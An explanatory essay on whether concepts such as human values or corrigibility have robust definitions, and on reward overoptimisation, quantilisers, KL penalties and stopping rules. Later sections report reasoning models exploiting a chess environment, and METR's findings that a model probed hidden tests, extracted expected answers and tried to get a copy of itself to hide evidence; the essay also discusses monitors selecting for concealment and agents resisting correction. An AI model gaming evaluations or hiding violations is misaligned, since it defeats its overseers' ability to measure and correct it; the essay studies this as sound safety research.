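Nobody has found a true name for corrigibility, knowledge or human values. Either these definitions are hard to find or they don't exist. Researchers would see the same failed attempts in both cases, so they need other evidence to decide whether to keep looking.

### Why a missing definition may still exist

Wentworth argues from past successes that not every definition is an imperfect proxy. Entropy, computability and force all have definitions that stay accurate in conditions nobody had in mind when writing them. One such example is enough to prove the point, but it doesn't show whether a particular concept, such as wellbeing, has such a definition.

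Wentworth next argues that a concept looks messy until somebody finds its definition. As an undergraduate in systems biology, he told his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was too messy, but he later decided he had been completely wrong. He expects that most people before the mid-twentieth century would have called markets and reputations messy too, though both now have clean mathematical descriptions.

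If concepts look irregular at first whether or not they have a definition, then looking irregular is only weak evidence that a concept lacks one. Suppose every concept without a definition looks irregular, and so do 80% of those whose definition nobody has found yet. Someone who gave a concept a 50% chance of having a definition should lower that to 44% after seeing that it looks irregular. But the argument gives no reason to start at 50% rather than 5%. One reader worried that nobody could test Wentworth's claim, since he could always blame an irregular appearance on a poor model.

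Wentworth also argued, more speculatively, that whatever isn't simple structure behaves like noise, which is itself simple to describe. Suppose a hurricane turns left if an odd number of butterflies flap their wings at a certain moment, and right if the number is even. An observer watches a million butterflies but misses 30, each with a 10% chance of flapping. The chance that an odd number of those 30 flap is 49.9%, so the million observations are practically useless for predicting the turn. For almost everyone, an even chance of left or right is an excellent model of the hurricane.

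A description that treats details as noise can work for prediction, but a definition of value has to capture the details a person cares about, even if they look like noise statistically. Suppose Ben likes 500 of 1,000 songs, with no pattern to which ones. "He likes a random half" is the best short description of his taste, but it would be equally accurate for someone who likes only the other 500. A system that chose songs from this description alone would be wrong about half the time.

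### Three ways to compress a string

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, doubts that human values or pointers to them are simple. He finds the line between his "real values" and his biases thoroughly messy. He also pointed out that an untidy room has structure, unlike a random arrangement of atoms, but that people find this structure hard to use. Wentworth agreed, but thought he and Steiner differed over whether people could use such structure once they had worked it out.

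Steiner illustrated the disagreement with a string of 10⁹ bits that someone can compress to 10⁸. The compressed version might take several forms:

- Neat rules explain most of the string, and the remaining bits record exceptions.
- A few simple rules explain part of it, more complicated rules explain more, and this continues for as long as anyone has patience.
- Simple rules explain little. Many of the 10⁸ bits make up large programs that depend on one another, and changing a few of them would produce a very different string.

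To apply this to values, suppose each of the billion bits records whether a person would approve of a particular option. If a simple rule is right about 98.7% of the options and its errors have no pattern, recording the exceptions takes about 10⁸ bits. Someone could discard the exceptions and keep the rule as a short, mostly accurate definition. If the approvals instead followed a series of ever finer rules, stopping at any point would lose some accuracy. If they came from a tangle of programs, a short definition might be little better than guessing.

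Wentworth replied that if nobody can compress the 10⁸ bits any further, they are essentially a short program plus random bits, though the two may not separate neatly. Whether they separate seems decisive. Leaving out the list of exceptions makes 1.3% of the verdicts wrong, while leaving out an inseparable mix of program and random bits could remove nearly all the accuracy, even though the list and the mix are equally incompressible.

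Even the neat rule may be unsafe as a target, because a powerful system could find the worst of its 13 million errors. Values would have to be regular enough that the exceptions do little harm.

### Markets as pointers

An irregular value may still have a simple pointer to it. Nobody could list everything that makes a nail useful to roofers, carpenters and sculptors, but those buyers can all tell when a nail bends, and stop buying from its maker. Makers who want to keep their customers therefore produce useful nails without anyone defining "useful". According to Wentworth, a competitive market in which makers have reputations is the true name of a pointer to the value of nails.

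Steiner objected that a factory's revenue is a good guide to the quality of its nails only under conditions close to the present ones. It would fail if the owner were too clever, the economy too irrational or technology too different. Wentworth answered that he meant the market and the reputations together, not revenue. Because economists have a mathematical theory of markets, people know when this guide to quality will fail, including when the owner is clever enough or the economy irrational enough.

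Knowing the conditions is an advantage, but they are hard to meet. Buyers have to be able to judge what they bought. If a factory makes its nails cheaper with a coating that causes illness 20 years later, carpenters will prefer those nails and the factory's reputation will improve. If the coating pollutes a river, the people downstream have no influence on the price. Markets also give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and sellers can use advertising to change what buyers want.

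A powerful AI system could break several of these conditions at once. Like the carpenters, people judging its work could see whether the results look good but not what those results will do later. A simple pointer can therefore still fail under the optimisation it needs to withstand.

### Preferences that contradict one another

Byrnes, whose objections to defining manipulation raise a similar difficulty, agreed that pointing can be easy. "Steve's preferences right now" picks out his preferences exactly. He expects that people will eventually be able to write down the kind of learning algorithm that produced them, though not the 1.2 billion seconds of experience it learned from. But his preferences contradict one another, don't cover unfamiliar situations and might involve ghosts. An AI system can't simply maximise them, so somebody has to decide what it should do instead.

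This decision is a question of value. If the system asks Byrnes, he may not know, or may give an answer he would later reject. If it aims for whatever he will approve of in hindsight, it can succeed by brainwashing him. A rule for interpreting his preferences therefore depends on his preferences about how to interpret them, which came from the same irregular source. He thought it quite plausible that the rule would be messy too, but said he had low confidence in the argument.

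One reader tried to write a rule under which the system would consider small changes to what the person was going to do anyway, predict how much they would approve of each change before and after it, and recommend the change whose lower score was highest. A change that scores 6 before and 7 after would beat one that scores 3 before and 10 after. The reader acknowledged that a change could still seem reasonable at first and then turn the person into someone very different who also approved of it. Byrnes suspected that a powerful version without such failures would be rather messy.

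His argument doesn't rule out a simple rule, because people can have complicated reasons for choosing one. Majority voting, for example, is simple, though people have long argued about when to use it. But he shows that people can't choose the rule using mathematics alone, so they may have to make a decision about values before searching for a definition of human values.

### Options beyond human concepts

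Even if human values were perfectly regular, they might not cover everything a superintelligent AI could do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that such an AI would probably have options no human could have thought of, and that human concepts may fit those options badly. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he imagines ants that have aligned humans with themselves. He assumes that the ants' method works technically and that nobody enhances the ants' minds.

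Conitzer describes the results in seven imaginary memoirs by the humans. In one, the humans help only with tasks the ants understand. They build bridges and kill anteaters but never study disease, and colonies collapse when disease strikes. In another, the humans may study disease but take only actions the ants can recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. Humans rewarded for killing anteaters start to farm them.

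In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to accelerate some of them to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that this question has any meaning, because ants that could understand it would have to be different from how they are.

A definition of "ant hill" might be right about every ant hill on Earth, but there may be no right answer about whether a spaceship could contain one. This is a worse problem for anyone seeking a definition than ordinary distribution shift, because a definition can't stay faithful to the intended concept in cases where the concept itself is undefined.

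Some definitions avoid this problem. Zero mutual information rules out attacks that no human could conceive, and Turing's definition covers programs that no human could understand. The argument is much stronger for concepts such as dignity or a good life, which grew out of human circumstances. The argument also depends on how closely people resemble the ants, since people can extend their concepts through language, mathematics and science. Conitzer agrees that people still have a lot to learn. He sees no basis for confidence that humans can understand everything important, but he doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless.

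### Whether every evaluation leaves something out

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) claim more broadly that under any finite evaluation, an optimised AI system will neglect part of what people want. If so, no score that people could use in practice would be a true name for their goal.

In one model, quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has limited effort to divide among them. Suppose a report should be clear and accurate, both matter equally, and the score for each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best plan is to spend 50 on each, for a total quality of 14.1. If the reward covers only clarity, and the system gives equal weight to the reward and to the true goal, accuracy counts half as much as clarity. The system then spends 80 units on clarity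 and 20 on accuracy, and total quality falls to 13.4.

The result is correct for this model, but it depends on the assumption that the reward gives no weight to accuracy. A reward doesn't cause this neglect just by having fewer dimensions than quality. A single score equal to clarity plus accuracy has one dimension instead of two, yet a system that maximised it would divide its effort equally between them. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But if the score is the true goal, no other direction matters. Their theorem describes what happens when an evaluation omits something, but it doesn't prove that every evaluation must omit something.

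A better argument against relying on lists of checks is that the number of checks grows much faster than the number of tools. If every tool an AI system uses needs a check, and so does every pair of tools, then 10 tools need 55 checks and 100 tools need 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks needed for 10 tools but only 10% of those needed for 100. This is a good reason to look for a definition that covers every combination, as the definition of secrecy covers every attack.

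### When one concept becomes several

Sometimes the search for a definition ends with a proof that none can do everything people expected. Suppose a lender uses a program to flag applicants who will probably default on a loan, and people want it to treat two groups fairly. They might require the same share of flagged applicants to be real defaulters in both groups (equal precision). They might also require the program to flag the same share of defaulters in each group (an equal true-positive rate) and the same share of people who would have repaid (an equal false-positive rate).

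| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The default rates, the precision and the true-positive rates together determine the false-positive rates. Equalising the last row therefore makes one of the two rows above it unequal. Alexandra Chouldechova published a general version of this result in 2017. If the groups have different default rates, no useful program can meet all three conditions unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

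The conflict had already caused a public dispute in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported that a program American courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true. Each condition has an exact definition, but people have to decide which matters most in a given case, because more mathematics can't settle that.

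Collective preference has a similar problem. Suppose Ann ranks three cities as Athens, Berlin, Cairo; Bob ranks them Berlin, Cairo, Athens; and Cara ranks them Cairo, Athens, Berlin. Two of the three prefer Athens to Berlin, two prefer Berlin to Cairo, and two prefer Cairo to Athens. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the group has no consistent ranking.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. It must rank one option above another if everyone does, and it may compare two options only by how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these requirements make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

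People can still define something useful if they give up a requirement. They could ask how strongly each person likes each city, but they would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings. They could also limit the rule to questions where cycles can't occur. For example, if an odd number of people each rank budgets by how close each budget is to the amount they prefer, majority voting gives a consistent ranking.

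A reader of Wentworth's essay who had worked on collective values expected that people would often set out to define one thing, find a definition that works, and then realise that what they had defined should have a different name.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that an exact definition generally replaces the original concept. In 1950 he described "explication", the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one that should be similar to it, "fruitful" (useful for stating general laws) and, if possible, simple. Zoologists' concept of a fish excludes whales, which people used to call fish, but it supports far more true generalisations. In Carnap's view, it makes no sense to ask whether such a replacement is correct, only how satisfactory it is.

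This makes success easier, because researchers can drop awkward cases and don't have to match every intuition. But it is dangerous when people care about the old concept. Zoologists lost nothing by dropping whales from the category of fish. If a definition of wellbeing dropped friendship to simplify the theory, a system that maximised the result might leave everyone friendless. A definition used as a target therefore has to stay much closer to the original concept than one that only helps scientists state laws.

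### How much past searches prove

Wentworth could name twenty concepts with true names whether 90% of all concepts had them or only 2%, so such a list doesn't show how common they are. A fairer test would take every concept that scientists were trying to define in, say, 1900, and count how many now have a definition that people trust. The list would include probability, for which Andrey Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933, but also vital force, which biologists abandoned.

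Wentworth's experience with biology is somewhat better evidence, because he had expected the search for simple structure to fail. But Steiner pointed out that understanding an organism isn't the same as having a definition that stays accurate under optimisation. An explanation of how the organism works may hold only while its parts keep the same functions.

According to *Why Agent Foundations?*, few people have the skill to find true names, so most people never see one found and assume that it can't be done. In the discussion, Wentworth said that few people are like Shannon or Judea Pearl, who helped to formalise causality, so a failed search is usually weak evidence that a concept has no true name. He added that if many able people had strong incentives to find a definition and still failed, that would be real evidence that the concept is irregular.

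Failed attempts to find a definition are stronger evidence that none exists when the searchers are more skilled. Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of having a definition, and each independent attempt has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists. After 100 failures, the chance that it exists falls to 0.6%. If each attempt instead has a 0.5% chance of finding an existing definition, the chance that one exists falls only to 38% after 100 failures, but the next 100 attempts have only about a 15% chance of finding it. Real attempts aren't independent, because researchers read one another's work and may share a mistake.

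The philosophical search for a definition of knowledge comes fairly close to meeting Wentworth's test. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. In a similar example, someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours earlier has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know the time. Many able philosophers have proposed repairs to the definition, but none has won general acceptance. They were mostly looking for a verbal definition that fits every intuition, so their failure is weaker evidence against a mathematical definition with a narrower purpose. Far fewer people have tried to define corrigibility mathematically, so their failure is much weaker evidence that no such definition exists.

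### The 2026 debate about agency

In 2026, people in and around agent foundations argued about whether their field has a well-posed goal. Cole Wyeth, who works in the field, wrote *We are confused about agency* (Wyeth, 2026), in which he gave a probability of about 65% that the common complaint in the title is the wrong description. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but many different forms and mechanisms. He thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but doesn't expect an equally clean theory of bounded agents, whose computing power is limited.

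One critic replied that anomalies in a theory suggest a better one, as they did with space and time before Einstein. Another argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth answered that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists. He seems right. He prefers narrower questions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

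The post *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) suggests that the field's goal may be ill-posed, but points out that people give up after failing, without a principled argument that it is. A proper refutation would list every level of abstraction at which someone could define agency, and show that none of the definitions has enough content to support the proofs people want.

The post illustrates these levels with computation, which can be studied as what an ideal machine could compute, how difficult problems are, what is practical in our universe, or what a particular chip does. Even the most abstract of these definitions has enough content to prove that Turing machines and the lambda calculus compute the same functions. Nobody has shown whether any definition of agency has comparable content. The author describes the post as incoherent and under major revision, so it is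 at most a plan for a refutation.

In *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy*, IanWS (2026) warns against building theories on other theories until they can predict little about anything real. In the discussion, IanWS also advised caution about formalising inherently imprecise concepts. A reader asked why researchers weren't applying the mathematics of agent foundations to current language models, for example to find out which theory describes how a model updates its beliefs. A defender of the field replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. That is a good reason not to rely on experiments alone, but a theory meant to cover every agent should also cover those that already exist.

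New systems may also help people find the right concepts. In *Agent foundations*, Altair doubts that Archimedes could have worked out computability theory, even though he had people as examples of general-purpose computers. Nothing in his life would have led him to the idea of a computing machine. If agency is similar, it may have a definition that earlier researchers had little chance of finding.

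### When to keep looking

Before searching further for a definition, researchers can check whether people who know all the facts of a case still disagree about whether the concept applies. Two engineers who disagree about whether a device is secure can settle this by working out what a specified attacker could learn. But two people who know exactly how an AI system changed someone's mind may still disagree about whether it manipulated that person. If this happens often, researchers probably need to divide the concept or make a choice about values before more mathematics will help.

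A concept is more likely to have such a definition if separate lines of work lead to the same formula, or if a candidate explains something that nobody used to derive it, as entropy did with storage. Evidence that very different minds share a natural latent for the concept would also help. Counterexamples should become more technical as the search continues, and repairs should keep the right answers in earlier cases. It is a bad sign if every repair adds a number or baseline that someone has to choose by hand, especially if small changes to it reverse the verdict.

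An impossibility theorem gives researchers a clear reason to stop looking for a definition that meets all the theorem's requirements, but they may still succeed if their purpose lets them drop one of those requirements. For example, a lender who must choose between equal precision and equal false-positive rates can ask which mistakes do the most harm. Someone who wants a rule that works for every possible vote may find that they only need one that works for votes on budgets.

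Researchers can also decide in advance what would make them stop, so that they don't excuse each failure. For example, a group trying to define manipulation could collect 50 cases on which people agree and set 20 aside. If three successive definitions fit the other 30 but fail on several of the 20, the group should suspect that it is only fitting each definition to the 30 cases, and try a different approach or a narrower concept.

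## Working with an imperfect definition

People who have no true name for what they want still have to give an AI system a target, so they use a proxy. They then need to know how far the system can optimise the proxy before causing harm, and how to keep it from going further.

### The rise and fall of the true score

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels to serve as proxies.

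The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they had a language model write *n* answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model so that its answers scored higher on the proxy.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on the proxy, at 0.23, and had a true score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest on the proxy was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but when averaged over many questions, the true score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls as the number of answers grows, while the proxy score keeps rising.

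They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised answers from the original ones. For best-of-*n* sampling this is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the best of 1,000 it is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If *d* is the square root of the divergence and *R* is the gain in true score, these curves fit the results well:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
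- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the second peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows the first curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Divergence in nats | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
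| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With about 24 million answers, the gain would be back to zero.

The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is unusually good, because the researchers chose it when they had data for at most 1,000 answers and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score peaked later and fell more slowly. With a language model five times as large, optimisation raised the true score less, but the score peaked at almost the same divergence. This suggests that the divergence at which the score peaks depends mainly on the proxy, though the researchers tried only two sizes of language model.

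Developers can't use the formula alone to decide where to stop with a new proxy, because they need true scores to fit its constants. Human ratings can serve as rough true scores, but people sometimes prefer answers that only look good. The experiment leaves out this error because its large reward model's scores are true by definition. Developers can't use a fixed number of nats of divergence as a safe limit either. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same proxy score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a lot.

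### Later experiments

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on people's comparisons between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. As a stand-in for true quality, the paper used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one from the dataset. Correcting for answer length, which such models tend to exploit, didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. Removing one known fault from a proxy may therefore leave enough others to cause the same problem.

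The decline isn't inevitable. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they knew both the true reward and the proxy exactly. They varied the worlds, the difference between the two rewards and the strength of optimisation. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems.

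### Models that exploit their scorers

The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but some models now do something close to that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* reports that when the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess program, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they couldn't win legally.

In June, METR (2026), which tests AI systems, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, as cheating. In one software task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the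 same set-up.

This made the result almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
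| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, though they come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model can do.

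METR also says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says the review was about confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared overt misbehaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if future models showed much less overt misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The number of violations a monitor detects is itself a proxy for the number that occur, so developers who train or select models to reduce it may get models that are better at concealing violations.

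### Choosing among ordinary actions

One way to limit optimisation is to keep a system close to what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantiliser, a method that Jessica Taylor developed at the institute, which works on the theory of AI safety. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by their expected value on the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

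The guarantee holds because restricting the choice to the top fraction *q* makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely and rules out the rest, so the expected harm can rise by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If ordinary actions have an expected harm of 10⁻⁶, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 10⁻⁴. The bound holds even if an adversary chose the proxy's mistakes, because no single action can become very likely unless it was already fairly common. A maximiser lacks this protection because it always takes the action with the highest proxy value, which may be the most harmful one.

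Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes any answer at most *n* times as likely.

A smaller *q* gives better results on the proxy but a weaker guarantee. Suppose ordinary actions have an average proxy value of 1 and an expected harm of 0.02 that the proxy leaves out.

| Actions to choose from | Average proxy value | Largest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
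| All of them | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Top 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Top 1% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.5 | 20 | −15.5 |

Here choosing from the top 10% gives the best guarantee of the four. *When to use quantilization* explains that this reasoning holds only if the effects missing from the proxy are harmful or neutral. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half have a hidden harm of a million. These cancel out for a system that imitates people. But if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 will do a million units of harm every time. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. If no action can do more than a small, known amount of hidden harm, people may as well let the system maximise the proxy.

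Quantilisers are also weak when choices are repeated. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person takes each with 1% probability, so the disaster normally has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A quantiliser that applies *q* = 0.01 separately at every step could make each step certain, and therefore the disaster too. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices and shows that finding the right policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, it assumes that costs are independent, which seems wrong for a disaster that arises only from several steps together.

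A system that only has to do well enough might also build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI thinks a quantiliser can avoid this if people rarely build one among their ordinary actions. The same protection limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If people would think of a particular cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10 million. The method suits tasks where the best tenth or hundredth of ordinary efforts is good enough. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any of the most important tasks are like that.

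### Penalties for leaving the original model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to how far the model has diverged from the original. They hope this keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model is accurate. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on the training settings.

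The penalty can also fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy's errors have heavy tails, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward without improving true value, while diverging very little from the original model. Suppose that under the original model an answer's error is at least *t* with probability 1/*t*². Errors of 1,000 or more occur once in a million answers. A new model that makes such errors in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average reward about 20 higher, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead makes errors of a million or more in one answer in 100,000, it gains the same 20 with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. More extreme errors therefore allow the same gain in reward with a smaller penalty.

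This cannot happen when the errors are light-tailed. If they were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats could raise their average by no more than about 0.4. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit when the errors and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit.

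To see whether real reward models have the loophole, Kwa and colleagues searched for texts that an open reward model scored very highly. If a language model used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, its divergence would be about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, so the loophole was useless here. Future reward models may have errors with heavier tails. Even then, training might not find the bad solution, because other solutions also score highly. Developers can also rule it out by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

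### When to stop

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward falls. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which policies improve by that reward's measure. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until the policy reaches a side, then along that side.

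For example, a hospital robot spends 20% of its time delivering medicines, 20% cleaning and the rest idle. Cleaning is really worth 2 and delivering 1, but the proxy reverses these values. Training at first replaces idle time with work, adding twice as much delivering as cleaning. When no idle time is left, the robot delivers for 60% of its time and cleans for 40%, and the true value of its work has risen from 0.6 to 1.4. From then on, it can raise its proxy score only by replacing cleaning with delivering. If it ends up only delivering, the proxy score rises from 1.6 to 2, but the true value falls to 1.

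Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this geometry that provably avoids the fall. To use it, people need an upper bound on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. The true reward is guaranteed to keep rising as long as the sum of this angle and the angle between the proxy and the direction of training is less than 90 degrees. In the example, the proxy and the true reward are 37 degrees apart. Once the robot has no idle time, the direction of training is 72 degrees from the proxy. The sum is 109 degrees, so training should stop. If people knew that the two rewards were at most 15 degrees apart, they could safely continue.

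*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for a general cap on optimisation, partly on the grounds that nobody can find the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. If people can't write down the true goal, they can't measure the angle that the stopping rule needs. The paper suggests that developers apply the cap by stopping training early, with a margin of safety, or by limiting how complex a model can be. It also predicts that capable agents under strong optimisation will resist correction because correction lowers their proxy scores, so people might not be able to undo the damage once a system is past the breaking point.

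The paper is right that the rule is hard to apply to a goal such as satisfying human preferences. But people who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a particular limit lies below it, and the paper doesn't say how large the margin should be. Restricting a model's complexity might even make things worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as answer length. Quantilisation seems a better basis for a limit because people don't need to know where the breaking point is, although they do need to know how harmful ordinary actions are.

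### When leaving something out does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off. In one of his examples, people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and the true value is *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best result has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure, people may use happiness alone as the proxy. Maximising it raises happiness to 4.25 but reduces beauty to 0.

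This illustrates a theorem that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses resources, optimising a proxy eventually drives all the features it omits to their lowest possible values. The result can be better or worse than doing nothing, depending on the starting point. Here the total ends at 4.25, which is a loss if happiness and beauty both start at 3 (a total of 6) but a gain if they both start at 2 (a total of 4).

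Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Neth objects that this condition excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get, and that it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. His own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every possible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Actual Balance holds when both features start at 3 but not when they start at 2.

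The harmful result follows almost immediately from the theorem and this condition, so the argument depends on whether the condition holds in a particular case. It seems plausible for things like friendship or health, which few people would give up completely for more of something else. But the theorem concerns the long run, assumes that the optimiser controls everything, and doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every feature but weights some of them wrongly.

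Neth argues that decision theory is hard to apply because a utility function that includes everything people care about is too complex to write down, and one simple enough to write down will eventually fail. Rules of consistency don't help, because an AI system that kills everyone could satisfy them. People could keep changing the proxy to track whichever features matter most and least at the time, but they would then have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

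His more modest suggestion is "chill optimization", which means optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping, improving the proxy and trying again. Gao and colleagues predict that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning should increase the gain in true score. They calculate that dividing training into *k* equal stages should add β*d* ln *k* to the gain, provided the constants stay the same at every stage, but they did not test this.

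Neth acknowledges that his approach requires people to notice that things are getting worse, know that the optimisation is responsible, and be able to switch the system off. It would fail if the harm took 20 years to appear, like the illness from a nail's coating. The approach is much more convincing for a public policy that officials can reverse than for an AI system that acts faster than people can judge the results.

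### Whether an agent needs a robust target

All these methods assume that the system tries to get the highest score on some measure. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that an agent with good values need not work this way. He compared two schoolchildren whose mother wants them to work hard. One comes to value working hard, while the other wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, and so has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The mother needs a judgement that can't be fooled only for the second child.

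On this view, a value influences which plans an agent thinks of and prefers, but it isn't a score that the agent tries to maximise over every possible plan. Someone who loves their dog doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger the feeling that the dog is happy. If they realised that a plan would only make them believe the dog was happy, they would reject it. The agent's idea of happiness can therefore be imperfect, as long as it works for the plans the agent considers.

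The main reply is that an agent that plans well has to compare many plans and choose one that looks best by its own judgement. This makes it subject to the optimiser's curse even if it never tries to fool itself, because wanting to avoid mistakes helps only with those it can recognise. For example, a buyer who wants a good house and views a thousand may well choose one whose faults they missed.

Turner's argument seems to rule out the most dangerous kind of search, the deliberate search for errors in an evaluation. The remaining errors come from ordinary selection, which does limited damage if the errors are small, or if they have light enough tails and don't depend too badly on true value. But his argument applies only if training produces an agent like the first child, and developers can't yet confirm that it has. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer to a task, it behaved more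 like the second child, though this behaviour alone doesn't show what the model values.

On the intermediate view from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, the need for a true name grows with a system's tendency to resist correction. One way to judge this need would be to test how hard it is to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. If simple methods are enough, a decent proxy with good monitoring may be adequate, but if only methods with a worst-case guarantee work, people need something much closer to a true name. The need may also differ between uses of the same model. Someone who asks for ten drafts of a letter and reads the best one before sending it can tolerate a much worse proxy than someone who lets an agent run a company's computers for a month.
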